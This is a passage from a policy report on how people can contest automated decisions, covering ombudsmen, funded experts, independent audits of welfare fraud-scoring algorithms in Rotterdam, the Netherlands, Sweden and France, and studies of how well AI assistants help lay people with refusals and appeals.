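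Appeals Centre Europe says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are also unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs to review the decision. YouTube has replied that the centre lacks the privacy safeguards to receive users' data, according to *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* in The Sun (Malaysia). Privacy is a real concern, though a user who asks for a review presumably wants the reviewer to see her own posts. Eder, Russo and colleagues also identify platform participation and information-sharing as limits on the system in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Some of them work for another dispute body, so they have an interest in stronger duties, but the complaint is plausible. An ombudsman for AI decisions would need the power to demand records and to bind the deployer, because making the deployer pay does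 not provide either power.

### Paying for the other side's expert

An ombudsman decides the case itself. In two other arrangements, the organisation pays for people who argue on behalf of those affected.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, whose tasks include checking that the employer obeys the laws that protect employees. Section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act lets the council call in an outside expert at the employer's expense where its work requires one. Normally the council must first use what it can learn inside the company. Since 2021, the Act has treated an expert as necessary when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Fall 4*, a worked case for law students, describes this presumption as irrebuttable. So an employer cannot object that its IT department could explain the system just as well, though the two sides still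 have to agree on details such as the expert and the fee.

BVAU, an association of in-house employment lawyers, objected to the draft rule. It told the German parliament that employers already put immense effort into software agreements with works councils, often just to confirm that they will not use any performance data, and that an unconditional right to experts could add a lot more. The objection is reasonable for a minor tool, but the cost is easier to justify for one that affects many people. If an expert charges €10,000 and the system affects 500 employees, the cost is €20 per employee, the same as one hour of the €600 claimant's time.

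Refused borrowers and benefit claimants have no works council. A law extending the German rule to them would have to name a representative, such as a tenants' association or a patients' group, give its expert access to the system, and provide for someone to settle disputes about fees. The presumption that an expert is needed would be easy to copy and is probably the most useful part of the rule, because without it a deployer could spend months disputing whether one is needed.

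The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides what the state's big private electricity and gas utilities may charge. A consumer or environmental group that takes part in a decision can claim its lawyers' and experts' fees if it would otherwise struggle to afford them and contributed substantially to the decision. The utility pays and recovers the money from its customers. The group can be paid for a useful contribution even if it doesn't win everything it asked for. This suits the slow work of understanding a technical system better than the American fee awards that halved the Arkansas lawyers' claim.

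The money still arrives late. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), dated 3 August, lists a claim for $91,724.58 that the Center for Biological Diversity filed in October 2024 and that was still with staff 22 months later. A small group could not wait that long. The money can also go mostly to one organisation. Under a separate California scheme for insurance, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog received $1.43 million in 2025, 97% of the total, according to Araullo's *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. Consumer Watchdog may have done nearly all the work, but then one group's priorities largely determine which problems get attention.

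This arrangement is hard to apply to AI mainly because a bank, unlike a utility changing its prices, can change its scoring model without asking permission. There is therefore usually no public proceeding in which a borrowers' group could take part. Rule-making is an exception. When Colorado's attorney general heard from the US Chamber of Commerce and privacy organisations on the draft AI rules, a levy on deployers could have paid for a tenants' group to send its own expert.

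### What an ombudsman may miss

Most ombudsmen wait for complaints, and people rarely complain about software they don't know about. In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, that it received very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although it cited a survey in which about three quarters of UK firms were using AI. The systems could be working well, or customers may be complaining about "my claim" or "my credit limit" without knowing that a model was involved. Complaint numbers are also an unreliable measure of how much AI affects people. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that the European Ombudsman handled 54% more complaints in 2025, partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people looking for help.

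An ombudsman's powers usually cover the deployer and may not reach the developer. The Financial Ombudsman Service can question a bank, but the bank may have only a score that it bought. The service also cannot consider complaints about financial advice from an AI platform that the FCA does not regulate. The European Ombudsman can investigate only EU institutions. When someone complained about the EU's code of practice for AI developers, including its rules on reporting energy use, the Ombudsman investigated the European Commission's handling of the code.

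Better records at the deployer would avoid part of this problem. The Financial Ombudsman Service wants the FCA to expect firms to explain clearly to the ombudsman and the customer how AI contributed to an outcome. It also wants the FCA to be clearer about what records firms must keep. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* goes further and supports a statutory right to an explanation. A bank that had to provide explanations would have to get the information from its supplier before buying the model.

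Even with full access, an ombudsman's staff may not be able to use it, because investigators weigh documents and personal accounts and probably few could test a model. This looks like the cheapest weakness to fix. The Financial Ombudsman Service plans to resolve 266,500 cases in 2026/27, so a technical team costing £1 million a year would add less than £4 to the cost of each.

The British design removes much of the risk that an ombudsman funded by the industry will favour it. Firms cannot refuse to pay the levy or choose a friendlier ombudsman. When a representative brings a case, the representative's fee rises when the firm's falls, so the service receives £760 in total whichever side wins and gains nothing by favouring either.

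Political control may be a bigger threat. The FCA appoints the service's chair with the Treasury's approval, as it did with Liam Coleman in October 2026, and the government intends to have the Treasury appoint the chair directly. The government also plans to require the ombudsman to find that a firm acted fairly if it met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, in line with their intent. This change responds to concerns that the present test leaves the ombudsman too much discretion, and firms have a fair interest in knowing the standard in advance. But for AI decisions, customers' protection would then depend on the FCA having written the right rule. If no rule required a bank to explain its model's score, the ombudsman would find it harder to call an unexplained refusal unfair.

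### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

One remedy for these gaps would be a single office for complaints about AI. Julie Won introduced a bill in New York City's council on 20 May 2026 that would create something close to this. Its office of artificial intelligence oversight would run an online complaints portal, review and respond to complaints, and recommend enforcement, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that supporters say the bill would address gaps in enforcing the city's hiring-audit law.

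The office would at least give people an obvious place to complain, which the city's 311 hotline did not. But it would resemble a specialist complaints desk more than an independent ombudsman. It would be part of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which missed most of the potential problems in the audits it reviewed, and its director would answer to that department's commissioner. It would deal only with consumer protection laws that the commissioner can enforce.

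A separate AI ombudsman would also create a new learning cost. A woman whose insurer refuses her claim knows that it is about insurance, but she may not know whether software or a person made the decision. Kémy Adé could not tell even with a disclaimer. An insurance ombudsman can take the complaint either way. Existing offices have begun to deal with AI within their own fields. The European Ombudsman, for example, has suggested how the Commission should stay accountable when it uses AI in decisions (*Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission’s use of AI*).

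A new office makes more sense where no ombudsman exists, as is often the case for private hiring, or as a technical service that other ombudsmen can call on. Under Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can already obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems, if they need it for their work. Where that isn't enough, they can ask the market regulator to arrange a test of the system. Most ombudsmen have no such way to get information without relying on the deployer. In *OCO Observations GS Regulation of AI* (2026), its comments on Ireland's AI bill, the Ombudsman for Children's Office asks the government to guarantee such bodies extra resources. Without them, the office might have no staff who could understand the technical files it had the right to request from developers.

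## Independent auditors and public-interest technologists

An ombudsman without technical staff could turn to two kinds of specialist. An *outside auditor* tests an AI system without working for its owner. A *public-interest technologist* lends technical skill to lawyers, agencies or campaigners who lack it, as the statistician did for the Idaho legal team. Many people do both. The auditors New York employers hire to test recruitment software fit the first definition only loosely, because the employer picks and pays them.

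### What different kinds of access allow

Reading published documents is the cheapest method. The Cornell students who searched for hiring audits found that employers had posted few. A practised reader will also notice when a percentage has no sample size, or when a test in last year's document is missing from this year's. But reading alone cannot show whether the published statements are true.

The longest documents of this kind are the technical reports that AI companies issue with new general-purpose models, which can exceed a hundred pages. A lay person could check a few of their claims, such as that the public chatbot declines a certain kind of request or that a named outside body took part in the testing. She could not check a score on a test whose questions are secret, or a result from a version the company never released. Specialists can at least judge whether a test was hard enough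 to support the company's conclusion. Their judgments are useful to regulators and journalists, but very little of this reaches someone who has received a refusal letter. If a bank uses one of these models to draft its refusals, the developer's report will not cover the bank's instructions to the model or the records the bank supplied.

An auditor can also request unpublished records. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an assessment by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions of the machine learning system it uses to vet Universal Credit payments. The public learned from this that the department had found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed. But a request can only produce records that exist. France's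 family benefits fund admitted to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, that it had never audited its model for bias. Requests can also cost money. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries for its series on welfare algorithms, some in places like Ireland where journalists increasingly have to pay fees.

When a system's owner will not cooperate, an auditor can collect data from the people affected. Those people can request their own files under data protection law and pool them, or their lawyers can count cases. This can reveal a pattern that nobody inside the organisation has reported, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because people who come forward may differ from those who don't.

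Auditors can also test a system with made-up cases without the owner's help. For example, an auditor submits the same job application twice, changing one detail, such as the name. If the results keep differing, the detail affects the outcome. The test does not show why, or how many real applicants have been hurt. It also does not work for a benefit-fraud score, because the public cannot submit cases to the scoring software, and inventing a claim would probably be a crime.

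Auditors have the fullest access when they can examine the model, its code and the data behind it, and Rotterdam is the best example. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports took nearly two years to obtain the code, the performance reports and finally the model, which used 315 facts about each person. Rotterdam withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of it instead, but the reporters found the individual records, without names, in the code of the chart file. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

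The reporters could now run an experiment:

1. They made two copies of the records, and set everyone's gender to male in one and to female in the other.
2. They ran both copies through the model.
3. They compared each person's two scores. Nothing else had changed, so any difference came from gender alone.

They repeated this for the other inputs. The model scored people higher for being female, young or a parent, for having little money, and for speaking poor Dutch, which is a rough indicator of ethnicity. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

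Even so, the reporters had no data on how often each group had actually broken the rules, so they could not tell whether women's higher scores were wrong. The training records also weren't representative of the city's welfare recipients. Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. The city dropped the model for good in 2023, after the investigation came out, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*.

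### Student grants in the Netherlands

Another Dutch investigation began with far less access and led to much larger payments. DUO, the student finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. It used a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address to decide whom to check for cheating. In 2023 the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative group Investico and other news organisations asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO. Of 376 clients, 367 had a migration background, according to a report on the case by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit.

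A figure of 98% is hard to dismiss, but it could not show whether the bias came from the score, the inspectors, or differences in who hires a lawyer. The minister immediately stopped using the risk profiles and switched to random checks. In March 2024, a report by the consultancy PwC confirmed indirect discrimination, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule had put some groups at a disadvantage. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students had won one in four of the court cases.

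DUO then paid Algorithm Audit to examine the whole process, with access the journalists never had. According to Ad Valvas, the software was twice as likely to rate students with a non-European migration background as high-risk, because they tend to live closer to their parents after moving out. Staff then looked at students' social media and other details and chose by hand whom to visit at home. They picked students with a migration background 6.2 times as often as the rest, and 1.8 times as often even among students the software had rated low-risk. Staff therefore seem to have added more of the bias than the software did.

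The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken the GDPR because it had no justification for treating students differently on these risk factors. DUO had checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance. In November 2024 the government decided to undo the fines and repayment demands imposed since 2012. This affects some 10,000 current and former students and should cost €61 million, or about €6,100 each, based on figures in Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). Many former students told DUO that the sanctions had harmed their mental health. In April 2026 the minister set out a process for damages claims in a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Education, 2026). The government has set aside €80 million to pay students up to €2,000 each, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO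 discriminated against*.

### Parental benefits in Sweden

Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom of information laws, yet its Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, was the least open of any agency that Lighthouse Reports approached. It had used machine learning since 2013 to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet first asked about this in October 2021. Over the next three years, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024), the agency rejected nearly all of their dozens of requests, and the reporters went to court twice. As a test, they asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it refused, saying the figures were confidential.

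They eventually got data from ISF, the public body that supervises the agency. ISF had concluded in 2018 that the fraud model did not treat people equally, and it released the dataset behind that conclusion, although the agency had refused to hand over the same file. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the dataset covered 6,129 parents who had claimed compensation for staying at home with a sick child and whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

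The random group shows how often different kinds of parents make mistakes when they have not been singled out, which the Rotterdam data could not show. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to flag them. Among parents who had made no mistakes, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag women as men, 2.4 times as likely to flag people with a foreign background as other Swedes, and over 3 times as likely to flag people without a degree as graduates.

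The agency preferred other measures. One that public bodies often favour is the share of flagged people who turn out to have made a mistake, and by that test men and women in Sweden were nearly level. An invented example shows how both results can be true. Take 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with 100 people in each group who have made a mistake. The software flags 100 women and 60 men, and is right about half of each:

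| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged, and had made a mistake | 50 | 30 |
| Share of flags that were right | 50% | 50% |
| Flagged, although they had made no mistake | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |

Half of the women's cases and half of the men's cases in these files are sound, so an investigator sees no difference between the sexes. But a woman with a correct claim is 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as a man with one. The first figure matters more for measuring the agency's wasted effort, and the second for measuring the burden on claimants. The agency later designed its own fairness check, which Lighthouse found the model would have passed. The first step of that check would allow the model to select nearly four times as many women as men.

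Lighthouse never saw the code or the list of inputs, so it could not say which facts determined the scores. ISF's data also came in five separate files, one for each characteristic, and nobody could combine them to examine groups such as foreign-born women. The agency did not dispute the calculations but argued that selection for a check is no disadvantage because a human makes the final decision. However, the agency delays people's payments while it investigates them.

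IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened a case in June 2025 with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, that cites the Lighthouse article. In September the agency under investigation replied that it had taken the model out of use about a month earlier. *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the processing IMY meant to examine had stopped. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that absence data from employers now served the purpose fairly well. By switching the system off, the agency also avoided a ruling that parents investigated earlier could have used. In November 2026 IMY began to examine the AI that Sweden's employment service uses to decide how to help jobseekers, and whether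 the jobseekers know about it (Kollega, *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering*, 2026).

### Family benefits in France

French campaigners want the kind of ruling that was never made in Sweden. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, analyses the data of more than 32 million people each month and calculates over 13 million risk scores. In November 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published a report on how the scoring works. According to member of parliament Couturier's summary in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, the program gives each variable a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, adds the weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise the score.

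In 2024, 15 organisations asked CNAF's director to withdraw the scoring. He did not answer, which French law treats as a refusal, and in October they challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. Amnesty International (2024) provides their application in English. Ten more groups joined in January 2026, including trade unions and an association of single mothers. The coalition has asked for a ban on the algorithm and wants the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice, as the Austrian court did for CK.

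The formula is simple enough that many claimants could follow it if they could see it. CNAF had refused to disclose the code in use. On 15 January 2026 it published code, but for a new model it had started using that month. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that it had asked for the version it originally challenged, which was in use when CNAF made the disputed decision, and had received no reply.

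The campaigners had other evidence. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), CNAF recognised the discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study, and the Défenseur des droits, France's national ombudsman, confirmed them in an opinion to the court. CNAF (2026) describes the new model's score as a decision aid and only one of three ways it finds files to check, alongside inconsistencies in the records. It has also set up an ethics committee that includes user associations. The coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026, but the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

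### From an unfair system to a wrong decision

These audits compare groups, so they cannot show that a particular claimant's case was handled wrongly. In the invented example, women and men had made the same number of mistakes, but the software flagged 40 more women than men, and nobody can tell which 40 women it should not have flagged.

The Rotterdam experiment could come close to giving each flagged woman an individual answer. If the city reran her own record as a man's and her score fell below the cut-off, it could tell her that it had investigated her because of her gender. The city has the model and the records, so this would cost very little. *Beyond Explanation* would let her request this test for herself. She might still not get any money back, because if the investigators had found income she had not declared, she would probably owe the same amount however they came to choose her.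 Her complaint would be about the selection and the intrusion and delay that came with it, which are harder to put a price on.

Most people will not get to make that argument. David Nolan of Amnesty International, whose team reviewed the Swedish analysis, pointed out that people can hardly challenge an automated process when they are unlikely to know they went through one. None of the Swedish parents would learn from the published dataset or the regulator's decision that the model had selected them.

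The Dutch government undertook to reverse every fine and repayment demand, presumably including some against students who really had been living at home. *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026), a parliamentary motion put forward that April, states a narrower principle, that compensation is appropriate for people wrongly labelled as fraudsters. But sorting the innocent from the guilty would have meant reopening 10,000 files, some of them over a decade old. That would have been slow, and it would have put the burden of proof back on students who had thrown away their old rent receipts. Paying everyone is much harder to imagine in France, where the scores cover millions of people.

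Some organisations try to connect the technical work to individual cases. Upturn, the American research group that helped to set up the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, gives technical help to lawyers who already have a client, so its findings can be used in a case. In France, Changer de Cap, a housing foundation and Amnesty's French foundation back Espace de droits, a free website that explains how the algorithms in public services work and offers tools for appealing, demanding an explanation and getting access to one's data. Changer de Cap and the housing foundation are also suing CNAF. The site gives claimants a starting point, but they still have to find it, suspect that a score was involved and write the letters themselves.

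### Who pays, and what goes unexamined

The people affected pay nothing for this work. Foundations and donors support newsrooms like Lighthouse, and universities supply researchers and, at Cornell, 155 students. The state also contributes. A publicly funded inspectorate supplied the decisive Swedish data, and government-backed auditors had already raised concerns in Rotterdam.

Auditors tend to study the systems they can get access to. Lighthouse centred its series on Rotterdam because it was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over its model, and Lighthouse acknowledges that the city was doing nothing especially novel. The most open city therefore got the worst publicity, which may have discouraged others from disclosing. The Swedish study looked at one benefit in 2017 because ISF had looked at it. Freedom of information law generally does not cover banks or private employers, which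 may be why so much of the best work concerns welfare.

Funders' interests also affect what gets audited, though the evidence here is thinner. A foundation that supports work on discrimination will get audits of discrimination, and a model that is equally bad for everyone may escape notice. Campaigners may also have a stake in the result. Amnesty International (2024) advised on the Swedish analysis and, on the day it was published, called for the system to be ended immediately. The best protection is to let others check the work. Lighthouse had academic experts review the Swedish analysis, and it published the data and code so that others can rerun it.

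Audits paid for by a system's owner are not always favorable, as DUO found. But DUO commissioned its audit after journalists had exposed the agency, and an agency that nobody has exposed can decline to order an audit.

### A legal right to data

EU law has made access to the largest online platforms' data less dependent on goodwill. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study "systemic risks" such as harm to fundamental rights. A national regulator vets the applicants, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Once the regulator requests the data, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it does not have the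 data or that release would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide what the researchers need. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

A separate part of the article lets a wider group, including non-profit bodies, use data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers.

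The funding rule partly addresses concerns about auditors' interests, since readers can see who paid. The vetting also makes it harder for a platform to pick friendly researchers. But the right does not cover benefits agencies, banks or employers, and the AI Act gives regulators and rights bodies access to technical files without giving researchers an equivalent. A similar article for high-risk AI would have let a university ask a regulator for the Swedish model in 2021, and Försäkringskassan would have had to give a reason within weeks. Lighthouse itself might have needed an academic partner to apply, because a newsroom is not a research organisation.

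## What AI assistants can take off the reader

Few people with a refusal letter will get a lawyer, an ombudsman or an auditor to look at it, but anyone with a phone can paste it into a chatbot. In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults by the British consumer organisation Which?, one in eight said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice. An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, or an agent that can also use websites and send messages for its user, and it costs little or nothing and answers within seconds. It takes over much of the work at some stages of a dispute and very little at others.

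### The refusal letter, step by step

Suppose Kémy Adé had had no lawyer and had given an assistant her refusal letter, her application and her employment documents.

| Step | What the assistant can do | Cost it lowers | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | Put the letter into French and explain the disclaimer about generative AI | Learning | Notice if the translation makes no sense |
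| Find the rule and deadline | Look up the work experience rule and the time limits for reconsideration and judicial review | Learning | Confirm the dates on an official page |
| List what is missing | Point out that the letter doesn't identify the software or include its output | Learning | Decide which gaps matter |
| Judge eligibility | Compare her real duties with the rule | Learning | Supply every relevant fact |
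| Draft the challenge | Set the false duties beside the real ones in a request for reconsideration | Compliance | Check each statement before signing |
| Track replies | Watch deadlines, send reminders and draft follow-ups | Compliance and psychological | Give the agent access to her accounts, and make the decisions |

The pairings largely follow Schmitz and colleagues' list of what AI agents could do about each part of administrative burden. They expect agents to ease the psychological cost by keeping the whole history of a case, so that people don't have to explain it again to each new official, and by chasing replies and handling rejections. Adé would still have worried about whether she could stay in Canada. The last row of the table is also mostly a future possibility. In almost all the surges in demand that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people had used AI to write text and then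 navigated the websites and forms themselves.

Agents can already do more than that. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an agent called OpenClaw whether his house was in a fair band for council tax, the UK's local property tax. It reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and proposed next steps. He stopped it there, but he thinks it would have gone on to compare floor areas, look up old sale prices, and write and submit an appeal, all for about 12p.

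### What an assistant cannot see

Loosemore's agent could have found nearly everything it needed because tax bands, floor areas and sale prices are public. Adé's assistant would have had only her letter, her papers and the published law. It could have told her that the duties in the letter did not match her application, but not whether the software or the officer had put them there. No assistant can see a score, a weight or a wrong record that the deployer has not disclosed. If a borrower asks why her bank gave her a low score, the assistant can list common reasons for low scores, and she may mistake them for the bank's reasons.

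An AI assistant can, however, draft a request for the missing facts, which most people would not know how to write. Adé could have asked for the officer's notes, the text the generative tool produced and the documents it worked from. A European borrower could ask for the data the bank holds, the profile it used and an account of the procedure, citing the judgment CK won. From January 2027, a refused tenant in Colorado could ask for the name of the system and the sources of its data.

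Drafting an access request may be the best use of an assistant in a dispute. The request is mostly standard text, a clumsy one does little harm, and the affected person can check the facts in the reply against her own life. The assistant can't make the organisation answer, though. At Canada's immigration department, 12% of access requests took more than a year.

### Models tested on their own

Assistants are weakest when information is missing, and a vague refusal letter leaves out a lot. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this with the help of Colorado's labour department by writing claims for unemployment benefits, some of which lacked a fact the official would need. In one claim, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25, where the usual rate is $32 to $38, and the worker quits within a week. The worker's eligibility depends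 partly on whether they objected to the cut, which the description leaves out.

Four leading AI platforms had access to the statutes and official guidance, but on incomplete claims they were right 15% of the time on average, because they usually answered yes or no when they should have asked for more information. When instructed to hold back, they also withheld answers in clear cases. A fixed procedure worked better, reaching 89% accuracy across all the claims. In this procedure, the model lists every legal requirement, marks which ones the facts support, and decides only if no gaps remain.

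*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* found a similar weakness in Korea. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used the official guideline on which cancer drugs the national insurer pays for to judge 222 cases, and got between 77.9% and 88.7% right. On cases that didn't include enough information to decide, they got only 44.6% to 70.3% right.

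When the facts are complete and the rules are simple, the best models make very few mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested on the English-language requirement for British citizenship got all the cases right.

Ordinary questions are messier. In September 2025 Which? put 40 of them, about money, law, health and consumer rights, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, clarity, usefulness and other qualities. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, and ChatGPT, the most widely used, got 64%. One question asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit for these tax-free savings accounts is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure. Newer models may well catch that error, but people who misunderstand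 a decision will often include the misunderstanding in their question.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested models on subjects including yes-or-no legal questions and eligibility for 50 government benefits, and found that their factual answers changed with the way the user wrote. For each legal question, the researchers used the American location where the model's answers varied most, so the legal results show how much answers can vary rather than how much they usually do.

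### Lay people using the models

In tests of a model alone, someone has already given it the right facts. In a study for *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, while the others included 68.1%. People remember their own disputes better than a stranger's, but they still have to know which details matter.

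Frank Bold, a Czech group that provides commercial and non-profit legal services, let the public ask GPT-4 questions. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) reports that 1,252 people sent 3,847 questions, 70% of which contained no facts about a case. About two thirds of the questions asked for general information, so some of the people who left out the facts probably wanted only that. The others had a particular problem but could have received only a general answer.

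The best evidence on how much of a model's knowledge fails to reach its user comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of an illness. Participants had to name a condition that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

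| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the AI were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of the description, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. The model mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users failed to pick it out.

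All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But exam questions and simulated patients did not predict how well real people would do, so high test scores alone can't show that the problem is gone. Showing that would take the same kind of trial with current models and refusal letters.

Some designers have tried to make the assistant ask the questions. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) presents a test in which an agent must question a user, in as few turns as possible, before judging whether she qualifies for a benefit. In *PeerCoPilot* (2025), a tool for behavioural health organisations, GPT-4 extracts a person's age, income and savings and passes them to fixed formulas, because GPT-4 alone might give outdated or wrong answers about eligibility. Formulas work for numerical rules, but they cannot decide questions such as whether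 a pay cut was unreasonable.

Reading a court judgment is perhaps the closest thing researchers have tested to reading a detailed refusal. For *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 Chinese people without legal training who had been through legal proceedings. Half found their judgment hard to understand, and 29 reported anxiety, helplessness or dissatisfaction because of it. They then built an AI reader that presents a judgment as a summary, a timeline, a chart of the reasoning and a table of which evidence the court accepted, with each item linked to the passage behind it.

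Sixteen lay people read one 14-page theft judgment with JudgmentLens and another as an ordinary PDF, and answered five questions about each. With JudgmentLens they took 10.4 minutes on average instead of 14.7, and they found the work less demanding. They scored 8.81 out of 10 with the tool and 7.75 without it, but with so few readers that difference could be chance. Their rating of their own understanding rose more clearly, from 3.95 to 5.45 out of 7. So the tool saved effort, but it may have raised confidence more than comprehension. The researchers had checked the generated material against the judgments beforehand, so the study cannot show whether readers would have noticed a mistake.

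The same people then read a third judgment with help from the chatbot DeepSeek. This reading always came last and used a different case, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. In interviews, some participants said they did not know what to ask because they did not know which points were important. One said they would have been "like a headless fly" without having read the earlier kind of case.

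### Complaints and insurance appeals

The largest study of outcomes, *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026), used software to detect AI-written text in 1,134,512 complaints made from 2015 to 2024 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that collects complaints about financial firms. The share that was very probably AI-written rose from near zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024. After the release, firms gave some form of relief in 49.3% of those cases, compared with 39.9% of complaints very probably written by people.

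People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also used how many households in each complainant's area have internet access and how many speak a language other than English at home. Both predict AI use, and neither should otherwise affect how a firm responds. Before ChatGPT, neither was significantly related to relief. With this method, the estimated effect of AI was 6.9 percentage points.

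In three experiments with 1,010 people in total, participants playing complaint handlers were more likely to grant relief when AI had made a complaint clearer and more professional, even though the facts were the same. This should help people with sound complaints and poor English. But a complaint that wins relief is not necessarily justified, and the advantage may shrink once every complaint is well written.

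An assistant could also improve the content of a complaint. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* finds that complainants with higher incomes and more education are more likely to ask explicitly for a refund and attach documents, which makes firms more responsive. A chatbot can easily remind other complainants to do both.

The evidence on health insurance is weaker. According to TIME (2026), the start-up Claimable charges about $50 for an AI-assisted appeal, and its co-founder Warris Bokhari puts its success rate at 80%. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* puts the rate at about three in four and reports that the company limits the software to selected medical studies, laws, policies and past appeals to keep it from making things up. Claimable covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments.

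Neither figure shows that AI improved anyone's odds of winning an appeal. People who appeal in Medicare Advantage already win about as often, and Claimable's customers may have stronger cases than most. A comparison with past years would not show whether AI helped either, because reversals were rising anyway in about 51,000 New York cases that Healthcare Dive describes.

Single cases are just as hard to interpret. A patient named Reisen won her third appeal over ADHD medication with an 11-page letter from a free tool, Counterforce Health. iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) reports that her insurer says a reviewer had overlooked her diagnosis and that AI did not influence its decision.

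The tools could still be worth using even if they don't change the odds that an appeal succeeds. Very few people appeal, though a one-in-three chance of getting a $3,000 treatment paid for is worth $1,000 on average. Helping more people send a competent letter may matter more than making each letter excellent.

### The cost of checking

An assistant saves its user work, but she then has to check whether its answer is right. The hypothetical claimant seeking €600 had costs of €350. If an assistant cuts her reading and paperwork to one hour in total, her costs fall to €190, and she should appeal if her chance of winning is above about 32%. Two hours of checking would raise that threshold to 38%, and eight hours would bring her costs back to €350.

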